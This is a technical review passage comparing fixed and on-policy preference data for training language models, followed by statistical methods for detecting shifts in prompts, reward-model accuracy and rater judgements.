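Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own responses as from the fixed data, while Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own responses as from the fixed data. Training on the fixed data changed Phi-2's score by only 0.2 points, or one or two prompts out of 805, and training on its own responses made it slightly worse. Sun and colleagues give no error bars, so the large differences for Llama-3 and Zephyr deserve more weight than Phi-2's results.

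They then trained every resulting model for a second round on each kind of data.

| First round, then second round | Llama-3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, fixed | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Fixed, on-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| On-policy, fixed | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| On-policy, on-policy | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Zephyr initially gained more from fixed data than from its own responses, but this reversed after one round on fixed data. Another round on the same dataset added 3.0 points, while a round on its own new responses added 12.5. Training alone didn't cause the reversal, because after a first round on its own responses, Zephyr still gained more from the fixed data (8.5 points) than from another batch of its own (5.5). Zephyr did best with fixed data first and fresh responses second, while Llama-3 did best with fresh responses in both rounds.

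One possible reason is that Zephyr's early answers were very short. The first round on fixed data more than doubled their average length. Asked to fill the gap in "She was wearing a ____ dress", the starting model answered "Red". A model can hardly learn to write a full answer from two of its own terse ones, but it can learn this from other models' answers. Training can also make answers too long. After a fixed round and an on-policy round, Zephyr answered the same request for a single word with a list of ten kinds of dress, describing each.

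### Two proposed stages

Sun and colleagues explain the results by dividing preference training into two stages. During "preference injection", the model hasn't yet learned the judge's preferences and rarely writes responses the judge would rate highly, so it learns most from diverse responses. During "preference fine-tuning", it already writes decent responses and learns most from good ones.

To separate these qualities from the source of the responses, they built another dataset for Zephyr. Llama-3 wrote two responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and PairRM labelled them. These responses were off-policy for Zephyr, but each pair came from a single model, as in on-policy data.

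| Source of responses | Zephyr's gain in round 1 | Gain in round 2, after a round on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | +12.7 points | +3.0 points |
| Llama-3 | +5.4 points | +8.6 points |
| Zephyr itself | +5.6 points | +12.5 points |

In round 2, training on Llama-3's responses produced about two thirds of the gain from training on Zephyr's own. Without the length correction, the two sources produced almost identical win rates, 37.0% and 36.9%. Much of the apparent benefit of on-policy data could therefore come from better responses, regardless of which model generated them.

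In round 1, the Llama-3 data helped Zephyr less than half as much as UltraFeedback did, even though GPT-4 Turbo chose a Llama-3 response over UltraFeedback's preferred response 58.8% of the time, so response quality doesn't explain the gap. Sun and colleagues attribute it to the greater diversity within UltraFeedback's pairs, but their evidence is indirect because they measure diversity by the difference between the log-probabilities that a model assigns to the preferred and rejected responses. That difference can be large for a long and a short version of the same answer, and zero for two unrelated answers.

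Another possibility is that UltraFeedback's pairs, which come from different models, often differ clearly in quality, while two samples from Llama-3 may be so close in quality that PairRM's ranking of them carries little information. The experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of diversity.

### The boundary measurement

Sun and colleagues also propose a test that tells a developer which data to use next:

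1. Take a sample of prompts from the fixed dataset, each with its two responses. They used 2,000.
2. Have the current policy write two new responses to each prompt.
3. Have the preference model compare each new response with each old one, which makes four comparisons per prompt.
4. Calculate the share of comparisons that the policy's responses win. Below 0.5, train on the fixed data. Above 0.5, train on fresh responses.

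They estimate the cost at 3.2% of one training epoch. (A table caption in the paper defines the score as the old responses' share of wins, but the algorithm and the reported results fit the version here.)

The justification starts from an ideal distribution $\pi_G$, whose log-probabilities reproduce the judge's preferences:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(\log\pi_G(y_1\mid x)-\log\pi_G(y_2\mid x)\big).$$

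If the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, $\pi_G$ is proportional to $e^{r}$. Sun and colleagues want to know whether the policy or the dataset's distribution $\mu$ is closer to $\pi_G$. They can't compute either distance, so they compare how often each distribution ranks two responses in the same order as the judge.

They then assume that the policy always gives its own responses a higher probability than the dataset's, and that $\mu$ does the opposite. For the policy, this held in 84% to 97% of the comparisons they checked, but they couldn't check it for $\mu$. Under this assumption, the policy agrees with the judge exactly when the judge prefers the policy's response. The score therefore depends only on whether the judge prefers the policy's responses to the dataset's. It doesn't measure diversity, which is supposed to define the first stage.

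### Prediction or redescription

Sun and colleagues assigned Llama-3 to the fine-tuning stage because fresh responses helped it more, so the stage alone can't explain why they helped. The boundary score provides an independent prediction. It exceeded 0.5 at all three of Llama-3's starting points and stayed at or below 0.25 for Phi-2. For Zephyr, it rose from 0.40 to 0.66 after the round on fixed data, which matches the reversal.

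They repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, and tried the SLiC loss on the original three models. Using the score to choose between fixed and fresh data gave the better source in 22 of 24 cases overall. This count overstates the score's success, because in eight of those 22 cases the two sources ended less than one point apart.

In one failure, Zephyr had a score of 0.58 after a first round on its own responses but still gained more from the fixed data. Sun and colleagues attribute this to low-quality on-policy responses, which beat the dataset's preferred responses only 46% of the time in a separate comparison. That comparison was harder because it left out the dataset's rejected responses, but it suggests that PairRM's judgments can differ from the final evaluation's. In the other failure, Llama-3 had a score of 0.66 after a round of SLiC on fixed data, but a round on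 fresh responses then cut its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%. Comparing responses with each other cannot predict such a drop.

A cruder rule, to use fresh responses whenever the model's starting win rate on AlpacaEval exceeds 15%, does just as well and is right in 23 of the 24 cases. The comparison favors this rule, because choosing 15% requires seeing the results, whereas the cut-off of 0.5 comes from the derivation. Still, the runs provide little evidence for two distinct stages. They fit the simpler idea that a dataset stops helping once the model writes better responses than those in the dataset.

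Sun and colleagues accept that a model can be in one stage relative to one dataset and judge, and in the other stage relative to another. The stage therefore describes how the model compares with a particular dataset according to a particular judge, rather than a property of the model itself.

### Responses from a much stronger model

If quality matters that much, a better fixed dataset should weaken the case for fresh sampling. In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to generate five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. They scored the responses with ArmoRM, a public reward model, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. They made the on-policy pairs the same way, using responses from the model being trained.

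A Mistral 7B model with only supervised fine-tuning, much like Zephyr, did clearly better when trained on pairs from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model than on its own. Models with fuller post-training did slightly better on their own pairs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 48.1% on its own pairs and 46.9% on Qwen's, and Gemma-2-9B reached 68.4% on its own and 65.8% on Qwen's.

Wang and colleagues found a near-tie for Llama-3, while Sun and colleagues found a wide gap for the same model. Llama-3 started at 22.6% in Wang and colleagues' evaluation, so pairs it hadn't written gave it about 95% of the gain that its own pairs gave. In Sun and colleagues' first round, that share was 33%. The two experiments differ in judge, settings and choice of pairs, so one can't assign the whole difference to a single cause. But UltraFeedback's responses come from much weaker models than Qwen2.5-72B, and the use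 of old, weak responses probably explains much of why "off-policy" data looked bad.

Size doesn't guarantee useful responses, however. When Athene-70B wrote the pairs for Gemma-2, the win rate was only 57.2%, compared with 65.9% for Llama-3.3-70B.

Wang and colleagues' method, InCo-DPO, combines the two sources. The stronger model writes the first two to eight tokens of a response and the policy finishes it. Wang and colleagues measure how natural a text is for the policy by averaging the log-probabilities of its tokens, adjusted for how certain the policy was at each point. Gemma-2's own responses score 0.91 on this measure and Qwen's score 0.54. When Qwen wrote a short prefix, the score was 0.90 and the average reward rose from 0.147 to 0.150, close to the 0.151 of Qwen's full responses. The win rate rose to 71.9%. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because they tuned its learning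 rate and prefix length but took the on-policy settings from earlier work.

In one of their examples, a prompt asked for a specific event, and the policy refused to provide one. When Qwen supplied the opening words "A few years ago", the policy described an event in detail. ArmoRM scored that response higher, although a user who wanted a true account might have preferred the refusal.

### Which half of the pair matters

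Pan and colleagues tested whether a good preference pair needs a good preferred response, a bad rejected response, or both. They collected five responses to each prompt, ranked them with a 27-billion-parameter reward model, and used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different pairings of the ranked responses. They averaged each result over three seeds.

When Pan and colleagues kept the worst UltraFeedback response as the loser and improved the winner from the "low" tier to the best, the win rate rose from 25.8% to 36.5%. When they kept the best response as the winner and varied the loser, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%. Widening the reward gap while keeping the same winners added at most 1.4 points. This is some evidence against weak contrast as the explanation for Zephyr's poor first round on Llama-3's responses, though they didn't test pairs of nearly equal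 quality.

Their theory explains why fresh losers add so little. For small $\beta$, the gradient of the DPO loss is approximately

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

If the loser $y_l$ is a fresh sample from the policy, the second term averages to zero because the policy's probabilities sum to one. This leaves the first term, which is what supervised fine-tuning on the winners would give. A more exact calculation adds a KL penalty.

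The experiment supports this. With fixed winners and freshly sampled losers, DPO reached 37.6% on UltraFeedback, while plain imitation of the winners reached 35.8%. On Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset, the figures were 19.0% and 18.7%. So if the developer of the coding assistant pairs each of its new patches with the same expert-written patch as the winner, sampling those patches adds little over imitating the expert.

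Pan and colleagues also conclude that the winners' quality sets a ceiling on the policy. This needs a qualification. They prove that if winners and losers come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, DPO's optimal policy is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=1$ and losers from the reference policy, the formula gives exactly $\pi_w$, so the policy can only match the winners. A smaller $\beta$ shifts the policy further toward answers that are more common among winners than among losers. Suppose the command with a sentence makes up 60% of winning Git answers and 30% of losing ones, while the bare command makes up 30% of winners and 60% of losers. At $\beta=0.1$, the policy's odds of choosing the sentence version over the bare command rise by a factor of $4^{10}$, about a million.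 It then nearly always gives the better answer, although 30% of the winners were bare commands. The policy can therefore beat the average winner, but the formula doesn't create answers better than the best in the data.

A small share of fresh responses still helped. When the dataset had good winners, adding 10% on-policy data raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and adding 20% raised it to 39.2%. With poor winners, the same additions raised it from 25.8% to 27.7% and 27.4%. But with good winners and 10% fresh data, the score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, fell from 58.6 to 56.7. Pan and colleagues tried no share above 20% because earlier work had found training unstable when it relied too heavily on on-policy data.

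### Six data settings and the strength of the KL penalty

Matrenok and colleagues compared data sources more systematically, using four training methods and two starting models, Llama 8B Tülu 3 SFT and Mistral 7B Instruct. Each method started from either the original model or a copy fine-tuned on the dataset's preferred responses, then trained on one of three sources: the dataset's own responses, the best and worst of six samples from the original model, or a random pair of samples from that model. In each of these six settings, they tried nine combinations of learning rate and $\beta$. They generated the samples once, before training, so these runs don't test continual sampling.

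On Magpie-Air, a dataset whose responses come from a stronger model than either starting model, most methods did best with the dataset's responses. On UltraFeedback, most methods did best with samples from the starting model, which writes better responses than those in the dataset.

The runs that only imitated the preferred responses had already shown the same pattern. Imitating Magpie-Air raised the Llama model's AlpacaEval win rate from 18.1% to 23.0%, while imitating UltraFeedback lowered it to 9.8%. A developer could use such a run as an inexpensive check. If the assistant gets worse after imitating a dataset's preferred responses, it probably has little left to learn about writing from that dataset.

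The best source also depended on $\beta$. In Matrenok and colleagues' own method on Magpie-Air, the starting model's samples worked best at $\beta=0.1$, but the dataset's responses gave the best overall result at $\beta=0.003$. Their method scores each response by its percentile among the starting model's responses, which helps explain the difference. At $\beta=0.1$, training raises the probability of the top 23% of the starting model's samples, so many of them are useful as positive examples. At $\beta=0.001$, it raises the probability of only the top 1%, and responses that good are much easier to find in a stronger model's output.

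A small $\beta$ is also risky because, at 0.01 and below, training moved probability away from even the dataset's preferred responses and toward text that nobody had scored. The researchers' best chat results came from such runs, but some improved quickly and then deteriorated sharply. They consider the approach unsuitable for a model that must handle many tasks, because tests on a narrow set of prompts can miss damage elsewhere.

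Repeated rounds of training are a safer way to move the policy as far as a single round with a small $\beta$ would. Each round multiplies a response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ before normalisation, so $N$ rounds multiply it by $e^{Nr/\beta}$ if each takes the latest policy as its reference. In theory, ten rounds at $\beta=0.1$ reach the same policy as one at $\beta=0.01$, provided the reward stays the same. The developer can also collect fresh responses between rounds.

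### When a fixed dataset was enough

In these runs, fixed datasets most clearly helped when their preferred responses were better than those the model could write. This was true for Zephyr on UltraFeedback, Mistral on Qwen's pairs and most methods on Magpie-Air. When the model already wrote better responses than the dataset's, as Llama-3 did with UltraFeedback, the old responses produced small gains in one round and almost none in the next.

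A weak starting model makes that condition easier to meet, but fixed data may still not help such a model. Pythia's win rate fell from 1.8% to 1.3% after a first round on UltraFeedback, yet this counts as a success for fixed data under the boundary score because fresh responses did slightly worse. Fixed data worked best on models that could imitate good answers but hadn't yet been through preference training.

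The evidence for using diverse candidate responses is weaker. It comes mainly from Zephyr's first round, where training on UltraFeedback worked better than training on higher-quality responses that all came from Llama-3. Weak contrast within the Llama-3 pairs could also explain that result. It is still a good idea to include responses from several models where possible, but these runs don't show how many models to use.

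Limiting the model's movement by not training for long on the same data also helped. Zephyr gained 12.7 points from its first round on UltraFeedback and 3.0 from its second. These gains don't show that a strong KL penalty makes fixed data sufficient, and Matrenok and colleagues found the opposite when the dataset came from a better model. The coverage theorems treat movement away from the data as the source of error, but in these runs, movement towards good responses already in the dataset also improved results.

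The coding assistant probably resembles Llama-3 more than Zephyr, because its developer is likely to start from a model with extensive post-training. Such a model may write better answers than those in an old chat dataset. The boundary measurement can check this for chat but not for code, because it compares new and old responses to the same prompt, and the chat dataset has no responses to the coding requests.

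### Who judged the responses

Models rather than people labelled the responses in all four studies. PairRM supplied the labels in Sun and colleagues' runs, ArmoRM in Wang's and Matrenok's, and a Skywork reward model in Pan's. GPT-4 then judged the responses to produce the AlpacaEval win rates. This design isolates response shift well because the same model labels old and new responses. But the gains from fresh responses required no new human labels, so a developer can't learn from these runs what such labels would add.

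As with simulated raters and the reward models that imitate them, the labelling model and GPT-4 may share preferences that users don't have. Pan and colleagues' results hint at this. Improving the winning responses raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 10.7 points but raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, by only 1.1 points. This may only be because DPO on chat data does little for arithmetic, but the difference shows how much the apparent benefit depends on the measure. Matrenok and colleagues trained on LeetCode problems, where test cases score the code, but their main results there compare training methods rather than sources of responses.

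The models whose win rates these studies compare are also small and old, with at most 9 billion parameters and dating from 2023 or 2024. Newer work still often uses a model in place of a human expert. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trains Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for alignment research experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert that criticises and scores them. Haiku also serves as the reward model, so that Opus has to judge fewer plans. One run trains directly on Opus's scores, which the paper treats as an upper limit on performance because it isn't practical for ordinary training. Even that limit is based on Opus's judgement, and a human researcher might rank the same plans differently.

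## Statistical tests for a change in the prompts or in the raters' judgements

The training comparisons varied the responses but kept the prompts and the judge almost constant. When the developer of the coding assistant moves from chat questions to engineers' requests, the prompts and the judges change as well. The developer can test for prompt shift on unlabelled prompts, without paying raters, but can't tell from prompts alone whether judgements have shifted or whether a prompt shift does any harm.

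### A classifier that separates old prompts from new ones

If a classifier can't tell training prompts from deployment prompts better than by guessing, it has found no evidence that they differ. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, turn this idea into a test with five steps:

1. Take equally many prompts from each set and mark them 0 for training and 1 for deployment.
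2. Shuffle them and split them into two parts.
3. Train a classifier on the first part to predict the mark.
4. Measure its accuracy on the second part.
5. Calculate how often guessing would do at least as well.

If both sets come from one distribution, the classifier has a 50% chance of being right on each held-out prompt. Its accuracy on $n$ held-out prompts then has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt n)$. For 1,000 prompts the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy above 52.6% is significant in a one-sided 5% test.

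The accuracy also indicates the size of the shift. Suppose 10% of deployment prompts are coding requests, which never occur in the training set, and the rest are unchanged. The best classifier recognises every coding request and labels everything else "training", so its accuracy is 55%. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's approximation, a test with about 620 held-out prompts, in addition to those used to train the classifier, has an 80% chance of detecting this shift. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the classifier's probabilities instead of counting correct answers, because a prompt given a probability of 99% is stronger evidence than one given 51%.

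A positive result means only that the classifier found some regular difference. To identify it, the developer can read the prompts that the classifier most confidently assigns to deployment, as Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton suggest in *Failing Loudly* (2018). For example, if a new version of the editor plug-in adds the same line to the start of every prompt, accuracy could approach 100% even though users ask for the same things as before. The classifier might also learn to recognise individual users, so all of one user's prompts should go on the same side of the train/test split. A negative result can mean that the classifier is too weak or the sample too small.

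### Kernel tests on embeddings

A kernel test needs no classifier. An encoder turns each prompt into a vector, called an embedding, and a kernel turns the distance between two embeddings into a similarity between 0 and 1. The test statistic, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\bar k_{\text{old,old}}+\bar k_{\text{new,new}}-2\,\bar k_{\text{old,new}},\qquad k(a,b)=e^{-\|a-b\|^2/\sigma},$$

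where each $\bar k$ is an average similarity within or between the sets. If the averages are 0.40 among training prompts, 0.36 among deployment prompts and 0.35 between the two, the statistic is 0.06. To see whether chance could produce that, the developer shuffles the marks and recalculates many times. If 12 of 999 shuffles give at least 0.06, the p-value is 13/1,000, or 0.013.

A positive result means the embeddings differ in distribution. *DataPrep-Bench* (2026) notes that, with this kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two embedding distributions are identical. But different prompts can have the same embedding. For example, an encoder that reads only the first few hundred tokens would miss a change in the source files further down a coding request. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that different representations can give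 different test results, and *Model Equality Testing* (2024) reports that the choice of kernel affects which differences a small sample can reveal. The developer should choose the encoder and kernel before testing, because trying several until one shows a shift makes false alarms more likely.

The kernel test compares every prompt with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the sample size. In *ASK-NN*, Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026) instead count how many points in a reference set have their nearest neighbour in the same set. With 1,000 training prompts, 1,000 deployment prompts and no shift, about 500 training prompts would have another training prompt as their nearest neighbour. A much higher count would indicate that the two sets differ. Their method ran on samples for which the kernel test needed too much memory. They tested it on synthetic data, machine-written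 text and hallucinated answers, but not on prompt logs.

Both tests work on groups of prompts, so they can detect changes that no single prompt reveals. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) looks for attempts to copy a model by comparing windows of traffic with normal traffic, since each query looks plausible on its own. A slow rise in coding requests is a similar problem because each request can look ordinary.

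### Topic shares

Developers can also group prompts into topics and compare the topics' shares. They cluster the embeddings of a pooled sample, without telling the algorithm which set each prompt came from, and read some prompts from each cluster to name it. The counts might look like this:

| Topic | Training | Deployment | Expected in each if shares are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 700 | 600 | 650 |
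| Writing | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Coding | 50 | 150 | 100 |

The chi-squared test squares each difference between an observed and an expected count, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results. Here the sum is 57.7. With three topics, chance alone would produce a sum above 5.99 only 5% of the time. A positive result shows which topics grew or shrank, but the test misses changes within a topic, such as coding requests that grow from one line to a whole repository.

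The test also assumes that prompts are independent, but prompts from the same user rarely are. If each set came from 100 people who each sent ten prompts on a single topic, it would effectively contain 100 observations, not 1,000. The statistic would then be 5.8, just short of significance. Taking one prompt per user avoids this error, which also affects the classifier and kernel tests.

### Easy to detect, and sometimes harmless

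Any of these tests would distinguish Chinese or Korean prompts from English ones, but a positive result doesn't show whether a reward model trained on English labels would do worse than one trained on labels in the other language. In Wu and Choudhury's translated Reddit data, a reward model trained only on English labels correctly ranked 68% of the Chinese pairs from a forum for simple explanations, the same as one trained on Chinese labels. For legal advice in Korean, the English-trained model ranked 60% of pairs correctly and the Korean-trained one 69%.

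Large samples make this problem worse, because with a million held-out prompts an accuracy of 50.1% is statistically significant. But a harmless shift can still be worth knowing about. *MAGDiff* (2023) points out that a shift with little effect on the model's accuracy can be a sign that deployment conditions have changed or that an assumption was wrong.

### Reward models on translated prompts and responses

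LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured the harm to reward models directly in an early study, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They tested a public OpenAssistant reward model on human-labelled pairs of summaries. They translated the prompts, the responses or both from English into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the languages.

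They also measured calibration, meaning how well the reward model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the pairs in which it gives one response an 80% chance of being preferred. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of pairs with similar confidence.

| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
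| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Accuracy fell by 6.6 points on unfamiliar responses but by only 2.0 on unfamiliar prompts. LeVine and colleagues then varied the size of the shift by inserting, deleting or replacing random words, and changes to the responses again hurt performance more than changes to the prompts. When a few words of the responses changed, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. With heavier changes, confidence fell too and calibration became excellent. Good calibration doesn't make a reward model useful, though, since a model that gives every pair 50% and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated.

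Even completely random prompts reduced accuracy less than LeVine and colleagues expected. This may be a weakness, because a reward model that mostly ignores the prompt and judges fluency or length would show the same pattern, and it would fail when a new prompt calls for a different kind of answer. Translation also doesn't change which summary is better, so the study can't show what happens when new subjects change which response is preferable. The study tested one reward model on one task, and LeVine and colleagues say that random word changes don't represent any real shift.

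### Scores for single inputs

LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect individual unfamiliar inputs with an energy score,

$$S=-\ln\!\left(e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}\right),$$

which is high when both responses get low rewards. In ordinary classifiers, low outputs for every class suggest that an input resembles none of the training classes. A randomly chosen pair with translated responses scored higher than a randomly chosen English pair 73% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. For translated prompts the figure was 63%, and for both together 77%.

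These scores are too unreliable to serve as an alarm. LeVine and colleagues report a false positive rate of 71% for translated responses. As this rate is usually defined, a threshold that passes 95% of familiar pairs also passes 71% of unfamiliar ones. If 100 of 1,000 pairs were unfamiliar, the developer would catch 29 of them, miss 71 and wrongly flag 45 familiar pairs.

As *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) notes, reward scores have no stable meaning across prompts, and the energy score depends on the arbitrary constant in those scores. Two bad answers to a familiar question can also look unfamiliar. A high energy score is therefore a good reason to send the pair to a rater, but not to conclude that the traffic has changed.

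Newer detectors use the reward model's internal activity. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. On an 8-billion-parameter reward model, a detector using these features found inserted comments, such as a fake editor's verdict, even in wordings new to the detector, whereas one using the raw activity did little better than chance. This result is about tampering, and new topics may change the internal activity in different ways.

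### What newer benchmarks add

By 2025 the best reward models scored above 95% on RewardBench, a standard test, but much of that accuracy depended on familiar wording. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered the test examples in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better, so the original labels still applied. The accuracy of a reward model trained in the standard way fell from 93.6% to 78.3% on chat and from 86.6% to 65.9% on reasoning. Some of the changes were adversarial, such as a comment calling each line of correct code bad. Paraphrasing alone lowered accuracy by about 5 points on chat and reasoning and nearly 12 on safety. Training the model to give paraphrases similar scores halved the overall drop on chat, to 7.9 points, but reduced accuracy on the original pairs to 90.5%.

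RewardBench 2, from Malik and colleagues, draws about 70% of its prompts from previously unpublished real conversations. Leading models score 20 or more points lower on it than on the first version. Unseen prompts can't explain the whole drop, because the new version also asks for the best of four responses instead of the better of two. A model that wins 90% of two-way comparisons would pick the best of four only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. The paper's PPO runs are stronger evidence on prompt shift, because the policy did significantly worse when the reward model's training prompts came from a different collection than PPO's.

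Accuracy can fall much further when the subject changes than it did with translation. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares separate reward models with DPO's implicit rewards. On RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset, both kinds ranked at least 97% of familiar pairs correctly but only 52% to 56% of pairs from other domains. On reworded pairs, the separate reward model was right 92% of the time and the implicit one 52%.

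How often reward models agree with people also varies by subject. In *DualEval* (2026), a public reward model picked the human winner in 71% of mathematics pairs and 57% of coding pairs, while a proprietary one did so in 88% and 74%. There were only 195 coding pairs, so each coding figure is uncertain by six or seven points either way, and the comparison leaves out ties.

### Why harm takes labels to confirm, and how many

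Suppose the reward model prefers a patch with a friendly explanation to one without. The prompts, patches and scores are the same whether or not engineers share that preference, so no calculation on unlabelled data can show whether they do. Finding out requires the engineers' own choices. Methods that estimate accuracy without labels therefore have to assume something about how judgements carry over from the preference data to deployment.

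The number of labels depends on the fall the developer wants to detect. Suppose the reward model is known to agree with people on $p_0=72\%$ of pairs, and the developer wants an 80% chance of noticing a fall to $p_1=67\%$, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. For a one-sided test,

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2=\left(\frac{0.739+0.396}{0.05}\right)^2\approx 515.$$

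The first number in the numerator comes from the false-alarm rate and the second from the 80% power. Halving the fall would roughly quadruple $n$.

If agreement falls from 72% to 67% only on coding requests, which make up 10% of traffic, overall agreement falls by half a point, to 71.5%. By the same formula, detecting that drop takes about 50,000 labels. If the developer draws labels at random but tests coding separately, about 5,150 are enough to include the 515 coding labels needed.

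| What the developer tests | Fresh labels |
|---|---|
| A fall across all traffic, old rate known | 515 |
| The same, old rate estimated from an equally large sample | 1,050, plus 1,050 old ones |
| A fall in one topic, using overall agreement | 50,000 |
| A fall in one topic, random labels, that topic tested separately | 5,150 |
| A fall in one topic, labels drawn only from it | 515 |
| A fall in any one of ten equal topics, each tested | 9,640 |

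The last row is higher because ten tests give ten chances of a false alarm, so each must use a 0.5% significance level instead of 5%. Topic shares can't confirm harm, but the developer can use them to decide where to collect labels.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the inputs that the classifier most confidently assigns to deployment. If agreement on those inputs has dropped to 55%, the formula gives a sample size of only 47 labels. But the inputs are chosen for being extreme, and some may simply be hard, so the result doesn't estimate the harm across all traffic.

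### Getting by with fewer human labels

*Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) trains a second model to predict which inputs the first will get wrong, and uses those predictions to rank new domains by the first model's expected accuracy. A developer could use the ranking to choose which topic to label first. The ranking still depends on errors in the new domains resembling errors in the old one.

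Another approach combines many AI labels with a few human ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tests this approach on real human choices between chat models, with human labels for a random 10% of the comparisons. For the coding assistant, suppose the reward model agrees with an AI judge on 80% of deployment pairs. In a small sample that people also label, the reward model agrees with people on 75% of the pairs where it matches the judge and on 35% of the others. Its estimated agreement with people is then $0.8\times0.75+0.2\times0.35$, or 67%, rather than 80%.

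The human sample must come from current coding requests, because the AI judge may make different errors on code than on chat. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that uncorrected estimates from an AI judge are generally biased and that a correction may work better for some models than for others.

### Anchor sets for judgement shift

To test for judgement shift, the developer has to have raters judge the same text again. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) separates a change in inputs from a change in labels for given inputs. The developer can isolate the change in labels with an anchor set, a fixed set of preference pairs that raters relabel at intervals, say 400 pairs every three months, with the same instructions and interface.

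Counting changed labels isn't enough, because raters disagree even when nothing has changed. If 73% of raters prefer the first response, two raters chosen at random disagree 39% of the time. At least two people should therefore label each pair in each round, to show how much disagreement is ordinary. If a share $p$ preferred the first response in the old round and a share $q$ does now, then

$$\text{disagreement between rounds}-\text{average disagreement within rounds}=(p-q)^2.$$

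If the share of raters who prefer one response to another falls from 73% to 60%, an old label and a new one disagree 45.4% of the time, compared with an average of 43.7% for two labels from the same period. The drift therefore adds only 1.7 points of disagreement. With $\beta=0.1$, however, the same drift changes the ideal policy's odds of producing the first response rather than the second by a factor of about 360. Raw disagreement therefore detects poorly some changes that matter a great deal in training.

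A test is more sensitive when it looks for a change in a suspected direction. For example, if each of 400 pairs gets one independent label in each round, and the share of labels favouring the shorter response rises from 45% to 53%, the 8-point rise is more than twice its standard error of 3.5 points. Opposite changes in two topics could cancel, so the developer should also look at each topic separately.

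Less careful raters can produce a similar change. Liu and colleagues describe models in which each rater's reliability multiplies the reward difference. Halving the reliability turns a 73% preference into 62%, but lower reliability can't push it below 50%. If a clear majority switches from one response to the other, inattention alone doesn't explain the change.

Having some of the original raters relabel the anchor set helps distinguish a change in people's opinions from a change in who the raters are. The pool of raters has changed if returning raters repeat their old choices as consistently as they did when asked twice within a week, while newcomers choose differently. Facts also change, as in the question about South Africa's president, so the developer should keep pairs that depend on facts separate from those that depend on taste. The anchor set also becomes outdated as prompts and responses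 change, so each round should add some new pairs and keep most of the old ones.

### Comparing raters with users

The same formula can compare two groups at one time. The developer asks hired raters and practising engineers to label the same pairs of patches, with at least two people from each group labelling each pair, and checks whether disagreement between the groups exceeds disagreement within them. Both groups should see the same information. If engineers can run the patches and raters can only read them, the groups may disagree because the engineers saw the results, rather than because the groups value different things.

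Even when a difference is real, the developer still has to decide how to respond. Liu and colleagues ask whether to target average, subgroup or individual preferences. For example, if most users are engineers but beginners need explanations, the developer has to choose between one compromise for everyone and different behaviour for different users.

### Private logs, sparse votes and repeated tests

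Many customers won't let a developer read their code. Some may allow topic counts, which are enough for a chi-squared test but not for labelling. A larger sample of the remaining traffic can't make up for the missing data from users who opt out. If those users account for 30% of traffic and the reward model agrees with 72% of labels on the rest, agreement over all traffic could be anywhere from about 50% to 80%. Recruiting some of the customers who opted out for a paid study would narrow that range.

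Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons yield plenty of data, but only from the few users who choose to vote. If 80% of users are satisfied, and 1% of satisfied users vote compared with 5% of dissatisfied ones, only 44% of votes will be thumbs-up. If a new button design then reduces voting among dissatisfied users to 3%, the share of thumbs-up votes rises to 57%, although satisfaction hasn't changed. Each vote also rates a single response, so it doesn't show which of two responses the user would have preferred.

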